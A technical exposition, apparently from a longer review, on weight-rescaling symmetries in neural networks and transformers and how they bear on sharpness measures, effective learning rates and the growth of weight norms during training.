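Their argument for a fixed distance ρ is general. Shrinking W until its norm equals ρ, and enlarging V to compensate, brings the point where W is zero within distance ρ. At that point the network gives the same output for every input, so the worst loss in the region is at least as high as that of the best constant prediction. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region fails differently, because the rescaled copies of a minimum extend without limit and every minimum counts as infinitely flat.

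Training need not reach such lopsided minima. SGD from a common initialisation starts with similar norms and changes their balance slowly, so comparing the sharpness of similarly trained networks may still be informative. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that flatter minima had tended to generalise better in experiments. They object that a function has no single sharpness within a fixed absolute radius, because the value depends on how its weights are scaled.

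### Measuring sharpness relative to the weights

The natural reply is to let the size of the perturbation depend on the weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness, which in its simplest form is the largest rise in loss over all perturbations ε that satisfy

√(Σ (ε_i/w_i)²) ≤ ρ.

Each weight can now change by a fraction of its own size. If a rescaling multiplies each weight and its perturbation by the same constant, the ratio ε_i/w_i and the perturbed function stay the same, so the permitted region contains the same functions before and after the rescaling. With ρ = 0.1, the loss in the two-weight example can rise by 0.011 from either minimum.

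Perturbations can also scale with the norm of a convolutional filter. The norm of a whole layer does not work, because each ReLU neuron in the layer can be rescaled by a different constant. Relative updates computed over a whole matrix have the same limitation. Suppose a matrix has two rows of norm 1, and a step changes only one of them, by 0.1. The relative update is 7.1%. If that row and its change are ten times larger, and the neuron's outgoing weights are ten times smaller, the same change in the function counts as a relative update of 10.0%.

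Kwon and colleagues trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training. They compared each network's sharpness with its generalisation gap, the difference between its loss on new data and its loss on training data. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. When only weight decay varied, the correlation was −0.297 for ordinary sharpness and 0.534 for adaptive sharpness. Weight decay changes the weight norms, so a fixed radius should be most misleading in this case.

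Later tests were less favourable. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) examined several versions of adaptive sharpness, mostly on transformers, and found that they did not predict generalisation well but instead correlated with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper minima had lower error on data from a different distribution.

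Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, attribute the weak results to the linear pairs inside attention layers. Adaptive sharpness corrects for the scale of individual weights but not for an arbitrary invertible M. Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats all weight settings that such a symmetry connects as a single point. In one version, the squared size of a change δG to a factor G is

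trace((GᵀG)⁻¹ · δGᵀ · δG).

If G is a single number, the formula reduces to (δG/G)², the squared relative change. It extends relative change to matrices whose features can mix. Perturbations follow curved paths that respect the symmetry, and approximating these paths by straight lines recovers adaptive sharpness.

Da Silva and colleagues compared the measures on small synthetic networks, on image classifiers based on the model CLIP, and on versions of the language model BERT that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives each measure's rank correlations with the generalisation gap, including those for both versions of the geodesic measure.

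| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks, synthetic data | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP classifiers, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

Accounting for more of the symmetry strengthened the correlation in all three settings, although it remained modest for BERT. Flatter BERT models generalised better, but among image classifiers the sharper ones did, which is a problem for the flatness hypothesis. Scaling perturbations with the weights keeps sharpness the same under rescaling, but it does not make flatness a reliable sign of good generalisation. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats scale invariance as desirable in such a measure but not essential, since rescaling is only one way that different weights can represent the same function.

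## Which rescalings hold in a transformer

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An embedding matrix E supplies a vector h for each token, and the layers above add corrections to this vector, known as the residual stream. In the common pre-norm design, each layer normalises its input first:

h ← h + F(Norm(h)).

Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. After the last layer, a final normalisation and an output head U produce one score, or logit, for every possible next token. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes the whole model as a single sum,

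logits = U · Norm(e + Σ a_l + Σ m_l),

where e is the embedding and a_l and m_l are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides them by their total to give probabilities. Although the model is full of normalisation layers, few of its matrices feed directly into one.

### Queries and keys

An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head multiplies the normalised input x of every token by a matrix W_Q to get a query and by W_K to get a key. Its score for tokens i and j is

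s_ij = (W_Q·x_i) · (W_K·x_j) / √d,

where d is the length of a query. A softmax over j turns the scores into attention weights.

Multiplying W_Q alone by a constant above one makes attention more concentrated. If two tokens score 2 and 1, their attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling W_Q raises the scores to 4 and 2, and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. Halving W_K as well restores the original scores. Multiplying W_Q by a constant and dividing W_K by the same constant therefore leaves attention unchanged, and each head can have its own constant.

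*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) shows that the paired rescaling of queries and keys remains exact in current designs. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) do not interfere with it, because they rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head, so they must use the same constant. A layer with 12 query heads and 6 key heads therefore has six free constants. Any biases must scale with their matrices.

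Without RoPE, multiplying a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves the attention scores unchanged, according to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). RoPE rules out most matrices that mix features because they do not commute with its rotations.

Many recent models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, apply RMS normalisation to the queries and keys before multiplying them. With this query–key normalisation, W_Q and W_K are each scale-invariant on their own, because each feeds directly into a normalisation layer. The Gemma 3 code in vLLM, a library for running language models, normalises each head separately, so the rows of W_Q that belong to different heads can be multiplied by different constants. The scores still depend on the gains, but multiplying the query gains by c and dividing the key gains by c leaves the scores unchanged.

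### Values and output projections

Each head also computes a value W_V·x_j for every token. It averages the values using the attention weights p_ij and multiplies the result by W_O, its part of the output projection:

a_i = W_O · Σ_j p_ij · W_V · x_j.

The attention weights do not depend on W_V, so nothing nonlinear acts between W_V and W_O. Multiplying one by c and dividing the other by c therefore leaves the output unchanged. More generally, W_O can undo any invertible mixing of a head's value features. RoPE does not affect this because it acts only on queries and keys. In grouped-query attention, several heads share a value matrix, so rescaling it requires the inverse rescaling of the output projections of all those heads.

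*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product, W_V W_O, as one reason why transformers are not scale-invariant. Multiplying both matrices by c multiplies the output by c², so scaling all matrices by a common factor changes the function. The compensating rescaling still holds, because multiplying one matrix by c and dividing the other by c leaves the product unchanged.

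### The three matrices of a SwiGLU layer

The usual feed-forward layer in current language models is SwiGLU, which has a gate matrix W_G, an up matrix W_U and a down matrix W_D:

m = W_D · (SiLU(W_G·x) ⊙ (W_U·x)).

The layer is linear in W_U·x when the gate stays fixed, so for each intermediate feature we can multiply its row of W_U by c and divide its column of W_D by c without changing the output. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks, each expert has its own row and column pairs, and rescaling them does not affect the routing.

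The gate matrix can't exchange scale exactly with either of the other two because SiLU is not positively homogeneous. With ReLU in place of SiLU, all three matrices could exchange scale. Lingle makes this substitution in *Stability Across Time* to simplify his calculations of how weight growth affects a layer's output. In older feed-forward layers, which have two matrices with GELU between them, the matrices can't exchange scale exactly.

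In trained models, the norms of paired projections seem to stay fairly close to each other. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examined such pairs in eight public models. Equalising the norms within each pair required multiplying one matrix by between 0.837 and 1.077 and dividing the other by the same number, so the larger norm was at most about 1.4 times the smaller.

The balance affects later training even though it does not affect the function. In the optimiser study, Kim rescaled the pairs in a saved model with 124 million parameters and resumed training. The loss barely changed at the restart, as expected from the symmetry, but by the end perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 3.78 higher than in the run without rescaling.

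### Gains and the output head

The gain before an attention layer scales the input of W_Q, W_K and W_V, so dividing the gain by c requires multiplying all three matrices by c to keep the output unchanged. With query–key normalisation, only W_V has to be multiplied by c, because the scale of the input no longer affects the normalised queries and keys. The gain before a SwiGLU layer scales the input of both W_G and W_U. Dividing this gain by c and multiplying both matrices by c is the only exact rescaling here that changes W_G.

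The last gain feeds only the output head, so the two form an ordinary compensating pair. Multiplying U alone by c multiplies every logit by c, which is equivalent to dividing the softmax temperature by c. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling U changes these to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The ranking stays the same, but the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first token is correct and rises from 1.41 to 2.14 if the second is.

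Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, tested how much this scale matters. They chose learning rates and weight decay that pushed the norm of U towards very small or very large values, while keeping the overall speed of learning about the same. With the final gain fixed at one, the loss was clearly worse at the extremes. When the model could learn the gain, even as a single number, performance stayed stable because the gain compensated for the norm of U.

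### Why the residual path breaks single-matrix invariance

W_O and W_D are not scale-invariant, even though the next layer normalises the residual stream before using it. The normalisation divides the whole sum h + F, while scaling W_O or W_D changes only F. Suppose h = (3, 0) and the branch adds F = (0, 3). The sum (3, 3) normalises to (1, 1). Doubling the branch's output gives (3, 6), which normalises to (0.63, 1.26). The branch now contributes more relative to the identity path, the shortcut that carries h unchanged.

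Scaling the matrices that produced h causes the reverse problem, as Liu and colleagues point out. The identity path carries the larger h forward, but the branch normalises its input, so it contributes as much as before. Multiplying the embeddings E alone by c likewise makes the first term of the sum larger relative to the corrections from all the layers.

### The joint symmetry of the residual stream

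In the example above, doubling both h and F gives (6, 6), which again normalises to (1, 1). This works for the whole model if the output head has its own weights. Multiply the embeddings by c, along with every matrix whose output goes directly into the residual stream, namely all the W_O and W_D. If the stream entering a layer is c·h, normalisation removes c and the branch receives its original input. The last matrix in the branch is c times larger, so the new stream is

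c·h + c·F(Norm(h)) = c · (h + F(Norm(h))).

Multiplying the embeddings and every W_O and W_D by the same factor scales the residual stream by that factor at every layer. The final normalisation removes the factor before the output head, so the logits do not change, apart from the effect of ε. Together these weights form one scale-invariant block, although none of them is scale-invariant alone.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) derives a more general version in which the factor varies with depth. Changing the factor between layers requires an extra multiplier on the shortcut. Ordinary transformers lack this multiplier, so only the constant version is a symmetry of their weights. The paper tests the general version on the language model Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards. In 32-bit arithmetic, no logit changed by more than 0.000014, while in a 16-bit format, rounding errors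 caused a drift of about 3%.

The factor can differ between tokens. *FPTQuant* (2025), a method for storing and running language models at low precision, uses this to bring the residual streams of different tokens to similar scales. It rescales the branch outputs to match. It needs no correction at the end because the normalisation before the output head removes each token's factor.

Biases on W_O and W_D are added to the residual stream, so they must also grow by c. Biases on queries, keys and values do not change, because they act inside the branch. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds the same division for a different symmetry, in which the features of the stream change order and sign. In its test on TinyLlama, a small model, with output biases added, the logits stayed the same only when those biases were transformed too. In the value–output pair,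 by contrast, the output bias stays fixed because the product of the two matrices does not change.

Some models tie their embeddings, using E as the output head too. In these models, multiplying E by c also multiplies the logits by c. If the final normalisation has a learnable gain, dividing that gain by c restores the function. Without such a gain, the joint symmetry is lost.

The joint symmetry can cause trouble in training because the loss does not limit growth shared by the whole block. Velikanov and colleagues gave the matrices learnable multipliers. When these had no weight decay, the ones at the ends of the branches grew without limit. Such growth increases rounding errors in low-precision formats. Light weight decay on the multipliers stopped the growth.

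### Normalisation after each branch

Some models, including Gemma 3, normalise the output of each branch before adding it to the stream:

h ← h + Norm(F(Norm(h))).

The added normalisation makes W_O and W_D scale-invariant as whole matrices, provided that any output biases scale with them. It does the same for W_V and W_U, because multiplying either by c multiplies the branch's output by c, and the normalisation removes that factor. W_G remains an exception. Lingle reaches a similar result for growing weights. If all matrices grow in proportion to T, the output of a gated layer with ReLU grows as T³ and the output of an attention layer grows as T², and the added normalisation cancels both. The calculation is exact only for normalisation without learned gains.

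The joint symmetry now involves the added gains instead of W_O and W_D. Multiplying the embeddings and all these gains by c scales the whole stream by c. If the added normalisation has no gains, every branch output has a fixed size, so no other weights can compensate for rescaling the embeddings.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Kosson and colleagues, 2026) uses normalisation after each branch in its dense models but not in its mixture-of-experts models.

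The table lists the result for each set of weights. The partners listed are for a model without normalisation after the branches. "Writing matrices" means all the W_O and W_D matrices.

| Weights | Scale-invariant alone? | Exact partner | What breaks the invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | With query–key normalisation | Each other, per head or group | Concentration of attention |
| Value | With normalisation after the branch | Output projection | Branch size relative to identity path |
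| Output projection | With normalisation after the branch | Value, or embeddings and other writing matrices | Branch size relative to identity path |
| Gate | No | Preceding gain, if up also compensates | SiLU is not homogeneous |
| Up | With normalisation after the branch | Down, per feature | Branch size relative to identity path |
| Down | With normalisation after the branch | Up, or embeddings and other writing matrices | Branch size relative to identity path |
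| Gain before attention | With both extra normalisations | Query, key and value | Attention scores and branch size |
| Gain before SwiGLU | No | Gate and up | Input to SiLU and branch size |
| Embeddings, untied | No | All writing matrices | Share of the residual sum |
| Output head, untied | No | Final gain | Softmax temperature |
| Tied embeddings | No | All writing matrices and final gain | Share of the residual sum, softmax temperature |

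### Scale invariance as an approximation

No matrix in a plain pre-norm transformer is exactly scale-invariant by itself, so exact invariance requires a change of architecture. *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) redesigned the language model BERT so that the loss would not depend on the overall scale of its encoder, the part between the embeddings and the output. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) explains that the redesign replaced the softmax in attention with ReLU and then normalised each row of scores. Multiplying W_Q and W_K each by c multiplies every score by c², which the normalisation cancels. The redesign also replaced GELU with ReLU in the feed-forward layers. The redesigned model trained with SGD, weight decay and gradient clipping performed almost as well as ordinary BERT trained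 with Adam. With SGD, ordinary BERT either needed small learning rates or diverged.

Most work on language models keeps the standard architecture and treats scale invariance as an approximation. Wen and colleagues note that many matrices are only approximately scale-invariant, but use the exact case as a local model of how weight norms change. Their optimiser fixes the norms of the attention and feed-forward matrices, including the gate, and leaves embeddings and gains unconstrained because their norms can carry information. In Liu and colleagues' loss-matching experiments, the ratio of learning rate to weight norm predicted the loss more accurately than the architecture's symmetries can explain, which is why they list the departures from exact symmetry.

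## Why the same step does less at a larger weight norm

Rescaling weights along a symmetry leaves the outputs unchanged, but it changes the slopes of the loss with respect to those weights. Optimisers build their steps from these slopes, so two copies of the same function can respond very differently to the same learning rate. For a scale-invariant block W, the difference follows from the identity

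L(c·W) = L(W) for every c > 0.

### Slopes and curvature

As c varies, c·W moves along a straight line from the origin. The loss is constant on this line, so its slope in the direction of W must be zero:

⟨W, g(W)⟩ = 0,

where g is the gradient. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weights. Arora and colleagues prove this for the loss on any single minibatch, so the noise in SGD's gradients does not affect it. Under batch normalisation it holds for each row of a matrix separately. In a plain pre-norm transformer it holds for the joint block of the embeddings and all the writing matrices, but the gradient of a single output projection can have a component along its own weights.

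Differentiating both sides of the identity with respect to W gives c·g(c·W) = g(W), so

g(c·W) = g(W) / c.

Making the weights ten times larger makes their gradient ten times smaller. Kosson and colleagues explain this through backpropagation, which computes gradients from the output backwards. The normalisation layer divides the summed inputs by their size σ, which is proportional to the weight norm, and backpropagation divides the gradient by the same σ. Arora and colleagues point out that enlarging the weights shrinks the gradient without reducing the loss, so a small gradient here does not necessarily mean that training is close to a minimum.

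Differentiating again shows how the Hessian scales:

H(c·W) = H(W) / c².

The function L(x, y) = x²/(x² + y²) shows all three properties, because it depends only on the direction of (x, y). At (1, 1) its gradient is (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). At (10, 10) the gradient is (0.05, −0.05). At the minimum (0, 1) the second derivative with respect to x is 2, and at the equivalent minimum (0, 10) it is 0.02.

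Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, tested the curvature result on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. They shrank the scale-invariant weights and kept all other weights fixed. As these weights shrink, the theoretical lower bound on the largest eigenvalue of the whole network's Hessian grows as the inverse square of their norm. The measured eigenvalue rose rapidly, in line with the bound.

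Higher curvature limits the learning rate. Near a minimum, gradient descent becomes unstable when η times the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than its starting distance. If ρ is the largest eigenvalue for a scale-invariant block of norm 1, the eigenvalue at norm ‖W‖ is ρ/‖W‖². Stability therefore requires

‖W‖ ≥ √(η·ρ/2).

With ρ = 200 and η = 0.01, the smallest stable norm is 1. At a norm of 0.5, the curvature is 800 and η times the curvature is 8, four times the stability limit of 2. In small batch-normalised networks, Li and colleagues found that spikes in the loss coincided with periods when a layer's norm stayed below a similar boundary, which they calculated from the curvature along the gradient.

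### Two effective learning rates

Let v = W/‖W‖ be the direction of the weights. Since g(W) = g(v)/‖W‖, a step of plain gradient descent gives

W − η·g(W) = ‖W‖ · (v − (η/‖W‖²) · g(v)).

The factor ‖W‖ in front has no effect on the output. The expression in brackets is an ordinary gradient step from v with learning rate η/‖W‖², which is therefore the effective learning rate for plain gradient descent. Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules*, trace the square to two separate causes: the gradient is smaller at a larger norm, and a change of a given length turns a longer vector through a smaller angle.

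Optimisers that normalise their updates remove the dependence on the gradient's size, so only the effect on the angle remains and the effective learning rate is η/‖W‖. Lyle and colleagues define both versions, and Liu and colleagues use η/‖W‖ for the matrices of language models. Some researchers also include the size of the optimiser's update u. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a 501-billion-parameter language model, calls η·‖u‖/‖W‖ the effective learning rate, which is the relative update without weight decay.

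Suppose a step of length 0.1 is perpendicular to the weight vector. The table shows how far the step turns the weights when their norm is 1 and when it is 10.

| Type of step | Weight norm 1 | Weight norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length of 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.57° |
| Plain gradient descent, same learning rate | 5.7° | 0.057° |

With plain gradient descent, the gradient at norm 10 is a tenth as large, so the step is only 0.01 long.

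When the step is perpendicular to the weights, the tangent of the angle they turn through equals the relative update. For small steps, the angle in radians is almost the same as the relative update, so an update of 10% turns the weights by 0.0997 radians. The two differ more for large steps. A relative update of 100% turns the weights by 45°, or 0.79 radians.

Arora and colleagues derive a practical equivalence from the effective learning rate. Multiplying the initial scale-invariant weights by C has the same effect on training as dividing their learning rate by C². This follows from one step:

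C·W − η·g(C·W) = C · (W − (η/C²) · g(W)).

If the weights are multiplied by C, a step with learning rate η leaves them exactly C times as large as the original weights would be after a step with learning rate η/C². The same holds for every later step. With C = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 therefore acts like a learning rate of 0.001 on the original weights. Arora and colleagues recommend that researchers report the initialisation along with the learning rate, since neither alone determines the course of training.

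For an optimiser whose step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size, the learning rate must be divided by C instead. With decoupled weight decay, the fraction η·λ removed per step must also stay the same, so dividing η by C² requires multiplying λ by C².

### Steps that are not perpendicular

Most optimisers change the gradient before using it, so their steps need not be perpendicular to the weights. Momentum sums past gradients, each perpendicular to the weights at the time. The weights have since moved against those gradients, so the inner product of the past gradients with the current weights tends to be negative. Subtracting the momentum then pushes the weights slightly outwards.

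Adam also divides each gradient entry by a different number, so its step may not be orthogonal to the weights even when the gradient is. For example, the gradient (2, −1) is orthogonal to the weights (1, 2). Adam's first step uses only the gradient's signs, (1, −1), whose inner product with the weights is −1. The cosine of the angle between the sign vector and the weights is about −0.32.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, give an exact formula for the angle φ between the weights before and after a step. If k is the cosine of the angle between W and the update u, then

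tan φ = η·‖u‖·√(1 − k²) / ((1 − η·λ)·‖W‖ − η·k·‖u‖),

provided that the denominator is positive. The numerator is the length of the perpendicular part of the step, which alone turns the weights. The denominator is the length of the weights along their old direction after decay and the rest of the step. When k is zero and there is no decay, the formula reduces to the relative update.

In the Adam example, a relative update of 10% with no decay turns the weights by 5.3°, compared with 5.7° for a perpendicular step. If k is −0.1 and the relative update is 1%, the correction is only 0.6%. A step along W does not turn the weights, however large its relative update is.

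Xiao and colleagues measured the correction while training language models with two versions of Muon, one with weight decay and one that held the weight norms fixed. The cosine k changed a lot at the start and then settled into a slowly varying negative range. After that, the correction had little direct effect on the angle, which depended much more on the learning-rate schedule and, in the version with weight decay, on the weight norm. Their analysis covers only the angle of the current step, and an outward push can still affect later steps by increasing the norm.

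Measurements by Graldi and colleagues support this for optimisers that fix the weight norm and set the relative length of each step to η. If the steps were exactly perpendicular to the weights, each step would turn a weight matrix by arctan η. In models with 124 million parameters, the measured angles matched this prediction for both Adam and Muon directions under four learning-rate schedules.

Even with Muon, the weight norm alone does not always determine the relative update. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) compares runs with and without a period of early weight decay, counting only the part of each step perpendicular to the weights. At one point after the decay ended, the smaller weights in the run with early decay should have made its relative step 17% larger, but it was only 7% larger. The perpendicular part of its update must therefore have been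 about 9% smaller, a difference that the ratio of learning rate to weight norm does not reflect.

### Gradient descent on unbalanced pairs

Rescaling a compensating pair, as in the LoRA example, shrinks the enlarged block's gradient and increases the other block's gradient.

Take the two-weight function f = a·b, and suppose that the loss falls by one unit for each unit that f rises. Gradient descent adds η·b to a and η·a to b, so the new product is

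(a + η·b) · (b + η·a) = a·b + η·(a² + b²) + η²·a·b.

For a small learning rate, the product changes by about η·(a² + b²). The change is about 2η at (1, 1) and 100η at (10, 0.1), although both settings give the same function. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts products of 1.2 and 11.001, close to the earlier results of 1.21 and 11.011.

The change in a contributes η·b² to this total, and the change in b contributes η·a². If a is ten times larger and the product is the same, the gradient of a is ten times smaller and any given change in a has a tenth of the effect. The contribution from a therefore falls 100-fold, just as for a scale-invariant block. But the contribution from b rises 100-fold, so the whole step has a much larger effect.

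The imbalance also lowers the largest stable learning rate. For the earlier loss ½(a·b − 1)², the largest curvature at a minimum is a² + b², so gradient descent is stable for η up to 1 near (1, 1) but only up to 0.02 near (10, 0.1).

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (*Path-SGD*, 2015) demonstrated the problem on networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 ReLU units each. They picked units at random, multiplied the incoming weights by ten times a random number and divided the outgoing weights by the same amount, which left the networks' functions unchanged. On four image datasets, SGD and AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, performed much worse from this unbalanced start. In many cases their errors were too high to fit on the plots. Path-SGD, which adjusts each weight's step for the sizes of the other weights on the same paths through the network, gave identical training curves from the balanced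 and unbalanced starts.

Separate learning rates can correct the imbalance too. *The Feature Speed Formula* (2023) proves that gradient descent follows the same path, apart from the rescaling, if each block's learning rate changes in proportion to the square of its scale. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) therefore requires a learning rate 100 times larger for a and 100 times smaller for b. If the original rate was 0.1, the step now adds 1 to a and 0.01 to b. Both weights grow by 10%, to 11 and 0.11, and their product is 1.21, as it was from the balanced start.

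In a ReLU neuron, an imbalance between the incoming and outgoing weights also affects which property of the neuron changes faster. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, studies a neuron with incoming weights w and a single outgoing weight a. The coefficient a·‖w‖ and the direction of w determine the neuron's contribution to the output. Under gradient flow, the coefficient changes at a speed proportional to a² + ‖w‖², and the direction changes at a speed proportional to a/‖w‖.

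A neuron with a = 10 and ‖w‖ = 0.1 has the same coefficient, 1, as a neuron with a = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 10, and for the same prediction error their coefficients change equally fast. But the first neuron's direction turns 10,000 times faster, because its incoming weights are smaller and have a larger gradient.

This can decide which neurons learn a feature. Wang simulated eight neurons that started with identical contributions and had to learn one target feature. When all eight had the same balance between incoming and outgoing weights, they shared the feature equally. When one had a relatively large outgoing weight and the other seven had the opposite imbalance, that neuron learned the feature alone and the others' contributions vanished. Both networks ended up computing the same function. Wang proves the result for gradient flow with normally distributed inputs, a sufficiently large imbalance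 and a starting direction not too far from the target.

### The argument from symmetry to relative change

The case for measuring changes relative to the weights can be written as five steps:

1. The effect of a training step is the change it makes to the function the network computes.
2. W and c·W give the same function, if necessary with a compensating change elsewhere.
3. W + ΔW and c·W + c·ΔW also give the same function, again with the compensating change.
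4. ΔW at W and c·ΔW at c·W therefore have the same effect, although one is c times longer than the other.
5. A measure of size that predicts the effect cannot depend on c. This rules out ‖ΔW‖ but allows ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

Defining a step's effect by the change in the function leaves out its effect on the weight norm. Two steps can produce the same function but leave the weights at different norms, so the next step will have a different effect even at the same learning rate. The argument therefore compares only single steps, and extending it to a whole run requires an account of how the norms change.

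Scale invariance is only approximate for single matrices in a standard transformer. While tuning its training recipe, Reflection AI tested how much the norm mattered by varying the peak learning rate between 0.5 and 1.4 times its best value, with the weight decay per step fixed. By the team's calculation, this changes the norm at which the weights settle but not the relative update. The validation loss was generally flat over a wide part of this range, so the weight norm had little influence on the loss in these runs, as expected from approximate scale invariance.

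Symmetry rules out absolute length as a measure of an update's effect, but the relative update is not the only alternative. The angle between old and new weights also stays the same when the weights and the update are rescaled together, as does a ratio of spectral norms. The ratio for a whole matrix can change when its rows are rescaled separately, as the earlier examples showed.

Two steps with the same relative update can also differ greatly in effect, depending on their direction. For a small change to a scale-invariant block,

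ΔL ≈ ⟨g(v), ΔW⟩ / ‖W‖,

which is at most ‖g(v)‖ times the relative update. A step along the gradient reaches this limit, and a perpendicular one has no effect to this order. The factor g(v) depends on the direction of the weights but not on their norm. For a given function and a given direction of change, the effect of a small step is therefore proportional to its relative size. As training changes the function, g(v) changes too, and a relative update of 1% may matter more at one point in training than at another.

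In a compensating pair, the relative changes of both blocks matter, as in the first two-weight example, where a grew by only 1% but b doubled.

### The objection from a single linear map

The strongest objection is that a matrix has no built-in tendency to respond to relative changes. For a linear map y = W·x, the change in output is

(W + ΔW)·x − W·x = ΔW·x.

The change in output does not depend on W. With x = 1, adding 0.1 to a weight of 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.1, and adding it to a weight of 100 raises the output from 100 to 100.1. The output rises by 0.1 in both cases, but the relative changes differ 100-fold. Whether that difference matters depends on how the rest of the network, or the loss, uses the output.

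The output head of a language model is not scale-invariant if the gain before it stays fixed. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies the odds of that token against any other by about 2.7, whether the logit was 2 or 20. The softmax depends on absolute differences between logits, so doubling the head's weights would not halve the effect of adding the same update to them.

When a normalisation layer follows the matrix, the effect of a weight change depends on its size relative to the weights. A weight change that adds 1 to the first summed input has the same effect as the bias in the earlier example. It raises the first normalised output by 0.15 when the summed inputs are (3, 4), but by only 0.018 when the weights are ten times larger, because the layer then divides the summed inputs by a larger number.

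A compensating partner works less directly. If the output is b·W·x, changing W by ΔW changes the output by b·ΔW·x, which does not depend on W as long as b stays fixed. The size of ΔW relative to W matters only when we compare networks that compute the same function, because a W ten times larger then requires a b ten times smaller. If both weights of f = a·b grow from 1 to 10, they do not compensate each other. Adding 0.1 to each weight then raises the product by 2.01, compared with 0.21 when both were 1. The same step has a larger absolute effect at the larger norm, even though the product grows by only 2% instead of 21%.

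Lyle and colleagues observed this contrast in small image classifiers. They trained the networks on random labels and replaced the labels with new random ones 500 times. The weights grew with and without layer normalisation, but the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights grew to unstable levels without it and shrank sharply with it. Performance declined in both cases because the unnormalised network had become too sensitive to changes in its weights and the normalised one not sensitive enough.

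The position of the normalisation layer also matters. In a plain pre-norm transformer, the outputs of W_O and W_D are added to the residual stream before the next normalisation, so the effect of a change in those outputs depends on its size relative to the whole residual stream, not to the matrix that produced it. *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026) finds a corresponding difference in sensitivity to the learning rate. The loss was insensitive to the learning rates of layers followed directly by batch normalisation. When normalisation came only after the residual connection, the loss was highly sensitive to the learning rate of the first matrix in the feed-forward layer, which is separated from the next normalisation by a nonlinearity and another matrix.

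## How weight norms grow and settle during training

The effect of a step depends on the weight norm, and each step also changes that norm. For a scale-invariant block, Pythagoras' theorem gives the change. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so the old weights and a step of plain gradient descent form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new weights form the hypotenuse:

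‖W_new‖² = ‖W‖² + η²·‖g‖².

Each gradient step increases the norm of the weights, whether it raises or lowers the loss. A step of length 0.1 takes the norm from 1 to √1.01, an increase of only about 0.5%. But the increases accumulate, because no later gradient step can reduce the norm.

### Growth without weight decay

Suppose first that every step has the same length s, as it roughly does under a normalised-update optimiser, and is perpendicular to the weights. Each step adds s² to the squared norm, so after t steps

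‖W_t‖² = ‖W_0‖² + s²·t,

and the norm eventually grows as the square root of t.

Under plain gradient descent the growth is slower, because larger weights have smaller gradients. Let G be the gradient norm that the block would have if its weights were scaled to norm 1, so that ‖g‖ = G/‖W‖. Each step then adds η²G²/‖W‖² to the squared norm. This raises the fourth power of the norm by about 2η²G² per step, so if G stays constant,

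‖W_t‖⁴ ≈ ‖W_0‖⁴ + 2·η²·G²·t.

The norm now grows as the fourth root of t. The table shows the norm under both laws, starting from a norm of 1 and a first step of length 0.1.

| Steps | Norm, fixed step length | Relative update | Norm, plain gradient descent | Relative update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.41 | 7.1% | 1.32 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 1.0% | 3.77 | 0.71% |
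| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.10% | 11.9 | 0.071% |

Even with a constant learning rate, the relative update falls during training, eventually approaching 1/√t for steps of fixed length and 1/√(2t) for plain gradient descent. These long-run values don't depend on the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times higher produces larger weights but, after enough steps, the same relative updates.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, checked this for Adam without weight decay. Momentum changes the constant, and their formula for the long-run relative update is

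√((1 − β₁) / ((1 + β₁)·t)),

where β₁ is the averaging rate of Adam's gradient average m. For their β₁ of 0.95, this gives 0.16% after 10,000 steps. They trained language models of 64 million parameters at a range of constant learning rates. At the higher rates, the relative updates of a query matrix converged to a single curve, and the validation loss was nearly the same whatever the learning rate.

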